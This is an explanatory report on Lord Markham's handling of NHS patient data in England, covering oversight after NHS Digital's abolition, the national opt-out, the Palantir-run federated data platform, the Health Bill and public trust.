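# Lord Markham on NHS patient data: oversight, opt-outs, secure data environments and public trust

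## Lord Markham's role and the data schemes that came before him

Lord (Nick) Markham is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. From 2022 to 2024 he was the minister responsible for data and technology in the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and he now speaks for the opposition on science and technology. In both roles he has argued that NHS patient records are a national asset for medical research and artificial intelligence, and that the NHS can use them only while the public trusts the safeguards.

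Lord Markham has repeated the condition about confidence himself. In a letter to the Commons Health and Social Care Committee, *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023), he wrote that explaining how the NHS uses data was "crucial for maintaining public trust". He returned to the point in April 2026, after a breach at UK Biobank, a research database that holds data from 500,000 volunteers. Approved researchers had downloaded the data, which then appeared for sale online, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). Westminster Brief's *Lord Markham*, an archive of his contributions, records him telling peers that the incident "goes to the heart of public trust" in one of the country's most important research assets.

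Markham worked in business before entering government. UK Parliament's *Lord Markham* lists him as a former finance chief of the retailer Laura Ashley, a director at Carlton and ITV, and chief executive of the pay-television company Top Up TV. In 2020 he co-founded Cignpost Diagnostics, a testing company, which he chaired until 2022. UK Parliament dates his appointment as a health minister to 22 September 2022, about two weeks before he entered the Lords. He left office on 5 July 2024 and became a shadow science minister that September.

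Data was a small part of Lord Markham's job. The government's description of the post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for the Lords)*, also covers hospital buildings, NHS finance, procurement and fraud. Under technology, it lists NHS IT and data "to support innovation", cyber security, and the federated data platform, a Palantir-led group's software for connecting NHS records.

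Lord Markham took advice on becoming the paid chair of Evogenix, a start-up that hopes to sell precision fermentation technology to bioethanol producers. The technology uses microbes to make particular substances. In *Advice letter*, Sir Laurie Magnus (2025) judged the risks limited because Markham had made no decisions specific to the company as a minister and the health department had no concerns about the privileged information he had seen. Westminster Brief's *EU-UK SPS Agreement* (2026) reproduces an exchange from 18 May 2026 in which Markham declared an interest "as chair of a biotech company" before asking about precision fermentation. He did not name the company, though the subject fits Evogenix. The start-up's business does not appear to depend on patient records.

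Express Test, part of Cignpost Diagnostics, is more closely related to his work as a minister. It did Covid testing and now sells health screening and staff medical checks to private clients. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) records that Markham kept his shares in it throughout his time as minister, having tried and failed to sell them. The health department told the committee that he took no decisions specific to the company. He did take decisions on the department's AI screening programme, but officials believed that Express Test does not operate in that area. The department was judging its own minister, and it may well be right, but the separation is less clear than with Evogenix. Markham has since declared the connection to the Lords, in an April 2026 debate included in Parallel Parliament's *All 41 Debates between Lord Markham and Baroness Finlay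 of Llandaff*.

### One record, two uses

When a hospital admits a woman with Covid, doctors use the test results and medicines in her record to decide whether to give her dexamethasone, a steroid. Using her record to treat her is direct care. A year later, a researcher might use the same record to study whether patients who had the drug suffered less from long Covid. Using records to learn about patients in general is secondary use, which also includes planning, such as working out where a region needs more clinics.

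Sir Martin Landray, who jointly led the RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments, raised the long Covid question at a hearing in July 2021, published as the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). He told MPs that nobody knew the answer, and that it could not be found in hospital records alone. People with long Covid see a general practitioner (GP) about their breathlessness and tiredness, and GPs in England mostly keep their notes in two commercially run systems that are separate from the hospital's.

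Somebody has to match the woman's two records. The usual method is to replace her name and other direct identifiers with a code, the same one in both records, so that a computer can join them without anyone seeing who she is. The result is de-identified data, which witnesses at the hearing called "pseudonymised".

The sharpest dispute of the morning was over how well this hides a patient's identity. Phil Booth of medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of patient records, argued that a full medical history is as unique as a fingerprint, so anyone holding one can in principle trace it back to its owner. If they could not, he added, the data would be of no use for research. Landray replied that a genome identifies one person almost perfectly, but someone who found one in the street could not tell whose it was without other information to match it against, and the law forbids that matching.

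Landray and Booth both accept that a determined person with the right extra data could identify the patient. Landray trusts the law and the controls to stop that person, while Booth wanted proof that they would. Simon Bolton, then interim chief executive of NHS Digital, the body that held England's national patient datasets, conceded that passing de-identified records on to others "presents a risk". If he is right, removing names only partly protects patients' privacy, which also depends a good deal on who handles the data and where.

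The data controller, the organisation legally responsible for deciding how personal data is used, decides who can see the woman's records. Her hospital trust is the controller of one record and her GP practice of the other. Each must satisfy data protection law and the older common law duty of confidentiality, and the House of Lords Library notes evidence that complicated rules make controllers cautious about sharing. In a Lords exchange in May 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Health Data* (2024), Baroness Blackwood counted 160 trusts and 6,500 GPs as separate controllers. A researcher who wants national data could wait a long time for them all to agree. In the decade before Markham took office, the health service twice tried to avoid this problem by collecting GP records centrally.

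### care.data

In the first attempt, care.data, NHS England and NHS Digital planned to build a national database that joined GP records to the hospital records NHS Digital already held. The database was meant for research and planning, not for doctors to use when treating patients.

Officials informed the public about the scheme by leaflet. In *Respond to the 700,000 requests to opt out of medical data sharing*, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Ludford compared the leaflet to a pizza flyer and wrote that only half the population received one. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, was among those who did not. Patients were included unless they objected, and Ludford thought even the right to object was a policy concession with no basis in law. Critics feared that identifiable records would reach insurers, private healthcare companies or the benefits department.

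Ludford was a committed opponent, and her writing shows it, but her most damaging point rests on an admission by NHS Digital. Patients could lodge a "type 1" objection, which kept their record from leaving the GP practice, and a "type 2" objection, which told NHS Digital not to pass it to third parties. NHS Digital admitted that it had failed to act on up to 700,000 type 2 objections because it lacked the resources and processes to handle so many. Ludford inferred that those patients' data could be going to third parties against their express wishes. She did not show that it had, but the failure to act on the objections was itself a strong reason to distrust the opt-out.

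NHS England halted the national roll-out in 2014 amid public objections, fell back on pilot areas, and closed the programme in July 2016.

Markham has not emphasised this history. When other peers have raised care.data in Lords debates, he has replied by talking about public confidence. In his 2023 letter to the committee, he discusses trust at length but does not mention the scheme.

### General Practice Data for Planning and Research

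The next attempt came in 2021, and its designers were more careful about which data to collect. Simon Madden, a senior official in NHS technology policy, told the Health and Social Care Committee that NHS Digital would collect diagnoses, symptoms, test results, medications, allergies, immunisations, referrals and appointments. It would not collect names and addresses, doctors' written notes, letters, images, or legally restricted information such as IVF treatment. It would also exclude medicines, referrals and appointments more than ten years old. GP systems would replace identifiers with codes before sending any data.

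The case for the programme was respectable. Lord Bethell, the innovation minister, called the existing method of extracting GP data "clunky and cumbersome". Landray pointed out that researchers had obtained GP records to study Covid under special pandemic rules, and asked why heart disease and cancer should be different. Nicola Perrin, speaking for the medical research charities, expected the programme to bring more consistent rules on access and less work for GPs.

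Booth objected mainly to what happened to the data after collection. He told MPs that NHS Digital sent out hundreds of copies of linked individual records every month, some of them to companies that sold analysis to their own customers, and that nobody outside had a full list of those customers. Perrin replied that the programme did not allow marketing, or insurance uses without consent. They disagreed partly because she used "marketing" to mean adverts aimed at patients, while he meant market research for drug companies. But Booth's point about the customer list still holds, because a ban on certain uses does little if nobody can see what the last buyer in the chain does with the data.

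Dr Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, described the programme's launch as soft and quiet. She suspected officials thought that, after the pandemic, they no longer needed to make the case for it. Bethell admitted that the government "got off on the wrong foot" and may have mistaken the programme for an IT project. When Jeremy Hunt, the committee's chair, asked whether the government would at least write to every patient, Bethell would not commit to it. He wanted to begin with GPs and was not persuaded that a letter would win patients over.

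By then ministers had already delayed the programme. The day before the hearing, the health minister Jo Churchill wrote to GPs replacing the deadline with a set of tests. The opt-out system, the communications and a secure place for researchers to work all had to be ready before collection could begin. By 22 August 2021 the *Guardian* had reported that "millions" had opted out. The House of Lords Library cites that article when it describes the scheme as suspended. In July 2026 the opt-out rate was 5.69%, or about one patient in eighteen.

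### The Goldacre review and Data Saves Lives

In April 2022 Professor Ben Goldacre published *Better, broader, safer*, a government-backed review of how researchers should use health data. Its summary described NHS data as "exceptional and globally important". A large share of the recommendations concerned secure data environments, computer systems in which approved researchers analyse records without taking copies away. Another recommendation addressed the complicated arrangement of data controllers. Two years later Blackwood pressed ministers to act on it and described two possible solutions, which were to make one national organisation the controller or to give access through a secure environment.

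The idea of a secure environment was familiar by then. Bolton and Byrne had both backed it before MPs the previous July, under its earlier name of "trusted research environment", and Booth had called for the same protection to cover hospital data too. A secure environment directly addresses his complaint about copies, but it does much less for patients who never received the leaflet.

The government responded to the Goldacre review in 2022 with *Data Saves Lives*, a strategy containing 102 commitments. It adopted secure data environments for access to data. In the first chapter, on trust, the government promised to discuss difficult questions with the public in depth, set a standard for doing so, and produce a "Data Pact" and a "Transparency Hub" to show how and why the NHS uses patient data. The public discussions were to include reform of the national data opt-out, which lets patients keep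 confidential information out of research and planning.

Markham told the committee that the government had delivered 60 of the 102 commitments by 30 August 2023 and that progress was going "well". That is 59% in a little over a year, a reasonable pace for a government strategy. But the figure counts every commitment equally, and the details he gave on trust are less encouraging. Officials had held three public discussion events, surveyed more than 2,000 people, begun a publicity campaign and built tools to track public confidence. The main exercise, in which about 100 representative members of the public would deliberate over several weekends, had only just received its funding, and Markham expected it to start in early 2024. He reported no completion date for the Data Pact or the Transparency Hub, and described reforming patient choice as a future priority.

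Those weekends followed the model of OneLondon, a series of public discussions in the capital. Madden had praised OneLondon to MPs in July 2021 and said officials were considering a national version. Two years later, the department was about to seek a contractor.

Lord Evans of Rainow gave the next delivery figure on 15 May 2024, while Markham was still in post. Answering for the government in the exchange on Parallel Parliament, he said "over two-thirds" of the commitments had been delivered. Two-thirds of 102 is 68, so the claim implies at least nine more commitments met in eight and a half months. Evans singled out "significant progress" on secure data environments. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat, credited the government for them but warned that a lot of health research data was still moving through older, less secure systems, and that a major breach would set research back by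 years. Evans agreed to take the request for urgency back to the department.

Evans was less receptive to concerns about GPs. When Lord Turnberg said that GPs were limiting access to their data because they felt that sharing it would betray their patients' confidentiality, Evans replied that he was not aware of GPs withholding it. Later in the same exchange, Lord Kamall, a former health minister from Evans's own party, told him that some GPs and trusts believe the data is theirs and lack the confidence to share it nationally.

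## Who checks NHS England's use of patient data

A GP who hesitates to share records nationally has good reason to ask who will look after them. Until February 2023, this was mostly NHS Digital's job. It collected the national datasets, de-identified them and handled requests for access. NHS England, which ran the health service, had to apply too. If its analysts wanted hospital records to plan cancer services, NHS Digital examined their application as it would a university's.

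The Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) advised NHS Digital on these applications. Dr Byrne, the National Data Guardian, called IGARD "an essential safeguard for public trust" in her annual report (2024).

On 25 January 2023 Markham asked the Lords to approve regulations that abolished NHS Digital and gave its work to NHS England. The debate, recorded in Hansard's *Health and Social Care Information Centre* (2023), was mostly about what would replace IGARD, the independent group overseeing releases of patient data. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who had taken health data legislation through Parliament twenty years earlier, recounted the group's origins. In 2014, after a public furore, the Partridge review investigated the sharing of patient data with insurance companies. The group overseeing releases at the time included staff members. After the review, officials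 replaced it with a wholly independent group, and responses to a public consultation in 2015 supported the change.

A 2021 review by Laura Wade-Gery made the case for the merger, calling for one organisation to be in charge of NHS data and technology. None of the peers who spoke opposed better technology. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, said she still had to print out her monthly blood test results and send copies to her consultant, because the two hospitals involved used different systems. In an interview summarised in HSJ's *NHSE must ‘demonstrate it is trustworthy’ on data says watchdog* (2023), Byrne said the merger made sense for efficiency but created "an inherent tension", since the same organisation would now both guard the data and want to use it.

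### What Markham offered instead

Markham's main argument was that the law would not change. NHS England would take on NHS Digital's legal duties along with its powers. It could set up a national data collection only if the health secretary directed it to or another body asked for one. It would have to publish those directions and requests, and could not go beyond them. Markham called this "a clear upfront control".

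He then had to address how NHS England would protect the data once it arrived. Until the merger, NHS Digital could remove names before NHS England's analysts saw the records. Afterwards, a team inside NHS England would do this, separate from the people who wanted to use the data. The final guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023), added that identifiable and de-identified records should be kept in separate computer environments where practical, with controls on the keys that turn codes back into names. Those controls matter more after the merger because one organisation holds both the coded records and the keys.

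A new data advisory group would replace IGARD. Most of its members would be independent. It would publish minutes and advise on NHS England's own requests as well as those from outside. NHS England would also keep a public register of its internal uses of data, like the existing one for external users, and report each year on how well it had carried out its data duties.

The advisory group and the register appeared only in statutory guidance, to which NHS England must "have regard". This means it must consider the guidance but may depart from it if it can justify doing so. Markham told peers that the courts expect "clear and cogent reasons". For example, inconvenient meetings would not justify dropping the advisory group, but NHS England might be able to defend a different arrangement that did the same job. If it ignored the guidance without good reason, the health secretary could use a power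 introduced in 2022 to order it to comply.

The guidance constrains NHS England fairly strongly but ministers much less, because the health secretary writes it and can change it after consulting NHS England and others.

### The objections

Markham saw no need for new duties in the regulations, because the existing legal framework dated from 2012 and "has stood the test of time". But IGARD was a non-statutory arrangement outside that framework, so ministers could transfer all of NHS Digital's legal duties without transferring the safeguard that peers valued most.

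Byrne had noticed this in December. An earlier draft of the regulations had provided for NHS England to obtain independent advice on its use of data, but the version before Parliament did not. According to Hunt, Byrne reminded the government that officials had promised the Commons Science and Technology Committee to put the oversight safeguards into regulations. The night before the debate, officials told Hunt's group that the parent Act did not allow the regulations to include those safeguards.

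Hunt also objected to NHS England staff sitting on the new group. The department thought they would make discussions more efficient. Hunt accepted that officials might need to present an application, but thought making them members was a grey area, and he pointed out that the government was reversing the change made after Partridge. Byrne later acknowledged that it was useful to have someone in the room who could answer questions at once, but still warned of "an uncomfortable shift in power dynamics". She was most concerned about public trust when the group was advising on NHS England's own use of data.

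The timetable was also tight. Minutes of a National Data Guardian panel meeting (2022) show that Byrne's office received the revised regulations and guidance on 7 December, eight days before ministers laid the regulations before Parliament. The department published another draft of the guidance on 23 January, two days before the Lords debate. Markham apologised that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had not seen the earlier version. Brinton asked who else had been left out. Markham maintained that the work was "neither rushed nor piecemeal" and had gone on for months.

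Lord Allan of Hallam, who had worked on NHS computer systems early in his career, was less interested in the drafting than in what outsiders would be able to check. He proposed four "locks":

1. NHS England should meet all the data protection standards that applied to NHS Digital.
2. A truly independent body should assess and authorise requests to use data.
3. NHS England should publish its data schemas, which describe the kinds of information each system holds without revealing anyone's records.
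4. It should publish its software code, so that outsiders could check that what it did with the data matched what had been authorised.

Markham replied that these "all sound very sensible to me" and that his officials agreed, though they would need to work out the detail.

The department had assured a Lords committee that NHS England would not be checking its own work, because its chief delivery officer would oversee its transformation directorate. Baroness Merron, speaking for Labour, could not see how that addressed the concern. NHS England has explained more fully that its analysts report to one executive and the staff who check on them report to another. This separates the two jobs, but both executives answer to the same board.

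Markham told Merron "I do not think that I have a good answer" rather than defend the department's, which was unusually candid for a minister. He added that the concern was quite right and that protections "such as the quadruple lock" needed to be in place. His welcome for Allan's locks was therefore more than politeness, since he had offered them as part of the remedy for a problem he could not otherwise solve.

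Hunt's amendment would have let the regulations pass but recorded the House's regret at the rushed consultation and the missing results. He withdrew it after Markham agreed to publish a review of the transition and brief parliamentarians on it. The Lords approved the regulations, and NHS Digital ceased to exist a week later.

### What became of the promises

IGARD, the group with the most experience of checking the use of patient data, received the draft guidance on 18 January 2023 and had until 20 January to comment. A Commons committee had already considered the regulations on 17 January, according to Hansard's *Draft Health and Social Care Information Centre* (2023). When asked about the two-day deadline, Markham said in Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2023) that the transfer had been "conducted at pace" because ministers wanted its benefits quickly. He added that the deadline was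 not a hard one and that former members could still send comments. This is a fair but limited defence, and it does not fit easily with his assurance to the Lords that nobody had rushed.

In another answer recorded by Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2023), Markham said he intended to finalise the guidance by the end of February. The department published it on 23 May, so NHS England held the data for nearly sixteen weeks without final guidance. Markham had warned peers there might be a gap and said existing arrangements would continue during it.

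The advisory group's terms of reference, which set out who sits on the group, how it votes and what it sees, took much longer. IGARD had begun helping to draft them by February 2023. That July, Markham reported in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2023) that an interim group was at work while NHS England revised the draft. On 29 February 2024, thirteen months after the debate, he was still promising a final version "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2024). The interim group therefore had no final terms of reference for more than a year, but it did advise on applications, using NHS Digital's published standards, and minuted its advice.

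The Advisory Group for Data's *AGD minutes* (2025) show that a meeting needs five members, at least three of them independent. On 7 August 2025, three independent members and three NHS England members attended, and the group agreed that one of the NHS England members would not vote. The independent majority that Markham promised therefore applied to votes, but the two sides were equal in number during that day's discussion.

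NHS England inherited NHS Digital's legal duties, which on paper provides the first of Allan's locks. The second is weaker than Allan wanted. Allan called for a body that could authorise requests, but *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data*, by the group's new chair, Dr Jon Fistein, describes its role as providing "expert advice and assurance". IGARD could only advise too, so Allan was asking for more than the old system had given. But IGARD, unlike the new group, had no staff among its members, and the new group collectively reviews mainly requests that are complex, novel or contentious. In the guidance, the department expects these reviews to become rarer as the group approves more precedents for routine cases. Byrne said the group "can only advise on what NHSE chooses to bring to it".

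Markham's department wrote about one and a half of the four locks into its guidance. NHS England may publish data schemas and software code, the third and fourth locks, but the guidance does not require it to. The guidance does call for the register of internal uses "as soon as is practical". The register can show the public why analysts wanted the data, but outside programmers cannot use it to check what the software did with the data.

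It is unclear whether the promised review of the transition ever appeared. The guidance provides for an annual review of its own contents and a yearly assessment in NHS England's annual report, but neither is quite what Hunt had secured. Markham's written answers of February, March and July 2023 and February 2024 do not mention the promised review.

### The Health Bill

Hunt and Allan predicted that Parliament would legislate again within a few years to move the data functions from NHS England to a new, separate body. The Health Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would take these functions out of NHS England, as they predicted, but would give them to the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care and abolish NHS England. The Secretary of State's own department would carry them out, using NHS England's staff and systems.

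The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) promises to keep the strict rules on access to identifiable records. But the Bill would remove several of the safeguards that Markham described. At present, the health secretary must direct NHS England to set up a data collection, and NHS England must publish the direction. Under the Bill, the health secretary would set up the collection themselves, wherever they thought it appropriate, so there would be no direction to publish.

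The duty to have regard to guidance would also disappear. The department reasons that ministers do not need a legal duty to heed their own guidance, which is logical enough. But the requirement for an advisory group depends on that guidance, and the fact sheet does not mention the group. The health secretary would not have to report each year on the data functions either. The department argues that Parliament can question ministers directly. This argument has some merit, because ministers would be answering for their own decisions instead of relaying NHS England's advice. The exchanges over the terms of reference are less reassuring, because peers asked repeatedly and learned mainly that the terms were still in draft.

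The health secretary could delegate most of the functions to another public body, so a successor to NHS Digital is possible, but the Bill would not require one.

The National Data Guardian's main concern is a power to declare that processing records "does not breach any obligation of confidence". According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, she asked MPs to remove it and suggested a narrower alternative, but the Commons committee approved the clause without deciding on the amendment that reflected her advice. The same evidence quotes an MP's complaint that the Bill does not guarantee patients the right to see who has looked at their records. In 2023, Merron asked Markham whether the NHS App would show patients this, and he did not answer in the debate.

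The Bill had reached committee stage in the Lords by late October, when the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) called for further scrutiny and amendment. It was still before Parliament on 1 December, when PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) urged ministers to write patient rights into the Bill. Until the Bill becomes law, NHS England keeps the duties that Markham gave it.

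Phil Booth's group medConfidential wants the Bill to limit what ministers can do. Its paper *Health Bill* (2026) recalls that the NHS collected GP data in April 2020 on a promise to use it only for the pandemic. By the group's account, a new health secretary decided in February 2026 that his predecessors' promise did not bind him and agreed to give the data to UK Biobank. The group proposes a clause that would bar any further use of data collected in an emergency. Markham's guidance could not have barred such use, because the duty to have regard to it fell on NHS England, not the health secretary.

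## The patient opt-out and the Palantir data platform

Since 2018, the national data opt-out has let patients stop the NHS using their confidential information for research and planning. They can opt out in the NHS App, online, or by phone, email or post, as Markham explained in *NHS* (2022), a written answer to the Lords.

NHS England records a patient's opt-out choice against their NHS number on a central system, the Spine, according to its *National Data Opt-Out*. The choice stays there unless the patient changes it, even after death. Organisations that want to use records for research or planning must check for opt-outs. The UK Health Security Agency, for example, checks patients against the central list through a secure messaging service, according to its *Approval standards and guidelines*.

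The opt-out is all or nothing, so a patient cannot accept a university's cancer study and refuse a drug company's. For this reason, the campaign group Foxglove and the Doctors' Association UK called it a "blunt instrument" in Foxglove's *The NHS Federated Data Platform and Palantir* (2023), and wanted patients to have a more detailed choice.

The opt-out does not cover direct care, or cases where the law requires an organisation to hand over information. Ministers can create such a requirement. In March 2023 a peer asked whether hospitals would need patients' consent to send data to NHS England through Faster Data Flows, a pilot that ran on Palantir's software. In *Palantir*, Markham (2023) replied in April that the health secretary had directed NHS England to collect the data, so "consent is not required". He added that hospitals already sent the same information by a slower route.

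### Care or planning

To schedule an operation, hospital staff may have to look in one computer system for what the patient needs and in another for a free theatre. The federated data platform (FDP) connects to both and shows the information together. Powell (2026) explains in the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each hospital trust has its own version and remains the data controller for it. The same is true of each integrated care board, the body that plans and pays for care in its area. NHS England runs a national version.

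Using the platform to book a hernia operation at a trust is direct care, so the patient's opt-out makes no difference. A care board that uses it to predict where more people will need hernia operations is planning, in the ordinary sense of the word. Powell lists planning among the uses at all three levels.

The opt-out might still not apply to some of this planning, because it covers only confidential patient information. Powell notes that the NHS removes names and NHS numbers when local organisations share data nationally. But Markham based his explanation almost entirely on direct care.

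### What Markham said about opting out

In November 2022, before the procurement began, a peer asked how patients could refuse secondary use of their data within the FDP. Markham answered that any patient could opt out, and that opted-out data "will be separated" before secondary use began. His answer implied that the platform would have secondary uses and that the opt-out would apply to them. In another answer that day, Markham said that Shared Care Records, which give clinicians the records they need for direct care, would operate separately from the FDP.

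By August 2023 Markham was describing the FDP as fundamental to direct care. Steve Brine, who chaired the Commons health committee, had asked whether the pilots had looked at patients opting out, and Markham replied that they had not set out to. The pilots used Palantir's Foundry software in more than thirty trusts to manage waiting lists and hospital discharges. Markham reasonably classed both tasks as direct care, which the opt-out did not cover. He also told Brine that clarifying how the opt-out applied to the full platform was a high priority, which suggests that his answer the previous November had not settled it.

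Ministers announced on 21 November 2023 that a group led by Palantir had won the contract. At about the same time, NHS England rewrote the answer on its website to the question of whether patients could opt out of sharing their data with the FDP. The old answer began with "No", but in the new one NHS England promised that the national data opt-out "will always be respected".

Asked why the website text had changed, Markham said that NHS England had refined it after feedback. In his answer of 4 December, published by Parallel Parliament, he said that the FDP would not use confidential patient information for planning or research. He also said that the opt-out would apply to "any relevant uses", but by his own account there were none. Both versions of the website were defensible, but the earlier answer, "No", was more helpful, because a patient who read the new version could easily have opted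 out believing that this would keep her records off the platform.

Markham consistently stated the rule that the opt-out covers research and planning but not direct care, but his account of what the platform would do changed. In 2022 he expected it to involve secondary use, with opted-out records held separately. By December 2023 he expected no secondary use of confidential information. The plans may well have changed during the procurement, but he did not acknowledge a change in either of the later answers.

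His successors have kept to the later position, with a qualification. In a written answer of 4 June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) said the opt-out "does not currently apply" to products on the FDP, and that the reason "in most cases" is that they support direct care. It added that the data controller would have to apply the opt-out if a product's purpose changed. The department did not give the reason for the remaining cases. In a Commons debate that April, published by Westminster Brief, an MP cited reports that the real reason was a legal direction from ministers, and complained that nobody had published the direction.

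Dr Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, had gone further than the department on 3 June, when she said that the FDP was "solely" for supporting care and that the opt-out therefore did not apply "at this time". She deleted the passage on 28 July. In her revised statement (National Data Guardian, 2026), she explained that the passage was outside the scope of her inquiry into contractors' access and may have caused confusion, but she did not say that it was wrong.

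The department also reminded patients of their right under data protection law to object to the use of their personal data. Patients send the objection to the data controller, which can refuse it on compelling grounds. In Hansard's *NHS* (2026), the Green peer Baroness Bennett said that more than 50,000 patients had made a similar request, writing to their local trusts to ask that their data be kept off the FDP.

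### Palantir as a technology provider

Markham made his fullest case for using an outside supplier on 22 June 2023, when peers questioned him about a new contract that extended Palantir's existing work without a competition. In Hansard's *NHS Procurement* (2023), he compared the platform to plumbing and asked them to think of the eventual winner of the platform contract as "just the technology provider, like Microsoft", with the NHS deciding how to use the data while the supplier ran the software.

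In his August letter, Markham added that the supplier would act only on NHS instructions and could not use or share the data for its own purposes. Many other IT companies already handled confidential patient information on the same basis. In June, Lord Allan of Hallam had asked what would happen if Palantir lost the competition, and Hansard records Markham's assurance that no data would remain on Palantir's systems.

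Baroness Boycott, a crossbench peer, was not reassured and told Markham that Palantir "wants our data" and had sold data from its work with others, though she named no example. According to Hansard, he replied that each institution would remain the data controller, and "sometimes it is the GP and sometimes it is the hospital". He said there were "no circumstances" in which Palantir or any other winning supplier would be able to see individuals' data.

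This was too strong. Ten weeks later, in the letter, he made an exception for "the carefully controlled circumstances of system maintenance". Then in 2026 press reports revealed that outside contractors could see identifiable records in the National Data Integration Tenant, which handles data on its way to the national platform. Byrne had not known. According to the privacy assessment that NHS England had shown her, only NHS staff had this access. NHS England has since apologised for the error, according to the National Data Guardian, and maintains that the access is technically necessary. Byrne said she could not verify that.

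Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that everyone with access needed a legitimate purpose and that their access was time-limited. An official added that NHS England reviewed contractors' access every three months and that a separate NHS England team audited it. These are useful controls, and Byrne reported no evidence of Boycott's main fear, that Palantir would exploit the data for itself. But some of the suppliers' staff can see patients' records, although Markham had told peers that suppliers would not be able to.

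His reply to Boycott also implied that GP records would be on the platform, since he counted GPs among its data controllers. Victoria Atkins, then health secretary, was more direct in February 2024. Asked in an interview whether the FDP would link GPs with hospitals, she said "we want to absolutely bring this together", as Digital Health's *Health Secretary* (2024) reported. In June 2026 an MP on the health committee was still calling primary care "a big data blank".

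Palantir's reputation may be part of the reason. Foxglove objected to the company's work for the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement, and to its co-founder Peter Thiel, who described British affection for the NHS as "Stockholm syndrome". Markham's assurances about data control do not address this objection, because a patient can believe that Palantir will obey its contract and still not want the company in the NHS.

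Gill told the committee that the NHS could not choose suppliers by "political preference or opinion". That is a sound principle for awarding contracts. But according to a *Guardian* report described to the committee, officials had warned her department's previous secretary of state that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to include GP data in the platform. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, said his area's own system honoured opt-outs and already included GP records, after long work to win public trust.

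### Whether the NHS can leave

The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones argued in the June 2023 debate that the extra contract embedded Foundry further in the NHS and made Palantir the obvious winner of the next one, which the Doctors' Association UK called "monopoly lock-in". According to Hansard, Markham took the opposite view, saying that the transition period gave every bidder "plenty of time" to get its systems in place, so the NHS could choose the best without worrying about continuity.

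Palantir first supplied Foundry to the NHS in 2020, for £1, and by Foxglove's count had earned at least £34 million from later contracts. Foxglove also alleged that Palantir designed its software to make data hard to extract, but this is difficult to check because Foxglove relied heavily on NHS staff who would not be named. Palantir's group then won the FDP contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years. Clement-Jones had predicted that result, but his prediction does not show that the competition was unfair.

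The first chance to leave the contract was in March 2027, at the end of its initial three years. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged the government to leave then and find a British or in-house replacement. Gill told the Health and Social Care Committee that the NHS was "not locked into Palantir". She and her officials said that the NHS owned the intellectual property in the tools and the common data model, and could transfer both to a new supplier.

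Hennessy was less confident. He said that because Palantir's product does everything in one package, an organisation cannot simply replace one component, as it could in a system built from several suppliers' parts. He agreed that organisations with little technology of their own beforehand were at the greatest risk of lock-in, and said they also benefit most from the platform.

In the end, the government kept Palantir as its supplier. *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (Novara Media, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an official review judged changing supplier within four months too disruptive. The health minister James Frith then told MPs that the contract would run until 2029, and that a new competition would start in the second half of 2027 and last about 18 months. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*,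 he also said "we must avoid over-dependence" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, reported Foxglove's view that the announcement could be a big step forward, but that ministers should have told Palantir its contract was ending now.

The extension shows the result of not having the long handover that Markham considered essential to a fair choice. It does not prove that Foundry is unusually hard to leave, because four months is very little time to replace any system that more than a hundred trusts use. The original procurement took over 15 months, and in June 2026 officials did not expect to finish reviewing the contract until early autumn.

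### The Foxglove poll

Foxglove hired the polling company YouGov to find out how patients might react to the platform. YouGov (2023) questioned 1,756 adults in England on 20 and 21 May 2023, six months before the contract award. It told them that the FDP would "bring together all NHS patient data into one single access point". It then asked the 1,537 who had not opted out, or were not sure whether they had, how likely they were to opt out in different circumstances.

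| If the platform went ahead with... | Likely to opt out | Unlikely | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies running it and having access | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Government officials having access | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| The NHS running it in-house | 26% | 47% | 28% |

When Brine raised the survey, Markham said it was hard to comment because he had not seen it, but suggested that it might not have fully explained the platform, its benefits or its security. He was right, as YouGov's one-sentence description mentioned no safeguards and made the FDP sound like a single national database. But respondents had the same description in mind when they considered an NHS-run platform, and far fewer of them expected to opt out of that. A poor explanation cannot easily account for the gap of 22 percentage points. YouGov did not name Palantir, so the gap reflects feelings about private companies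 in general.

Foxglove warned that the result implied more than 20 million further opt-outs, but the 48% was a very poor forecast of what people would do. The count in Foxglove's report closest to the award, from June 2023, was 3.3 million existing opt-outs, or between 5% and 6% of patients. In July 2026, after more than two years of the platform, the rate was 5.69%.

Foxglove also believed that the existing opt-outs were damaging the quality of NHS data. Another campaign group, medConfidential, disagrees. It argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that if opt-outs had materially affected research, scientists using the pandemic dataset would have noticed and said so loudly.

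### What the opt-out rate measures

The steady rate does not necessarily show that the public trusts the FDP. Markham did tell Brine that, to track public confidence, his department looked at how policy announcements affected the number of opt-outs. In December 2023 he told peers that the platform had been "as well received as it was" thanks to support from all sides of the House (Hansard, 2023).

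The national opt-out rate is a poor guide to trust in the FDP, mainly because opting out does not remove anyone's data from it. A patient who dislikes Palantir but understands the rules has little reason to opt out. The 50,000 patients who wrote to their trusts are not counted in the rate unless they also opted out nationally. The total also includes people who reacted to earlier schemes, because an opt-out lasts until the patient cancels it. According to Foxglove, more than a million people opted out in a single month in 2021.

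Many patients also do not know whether they have opted out. In the YouGov poll, 38% were unsure and 13% believed they had, more than twice the official opt-out rate.

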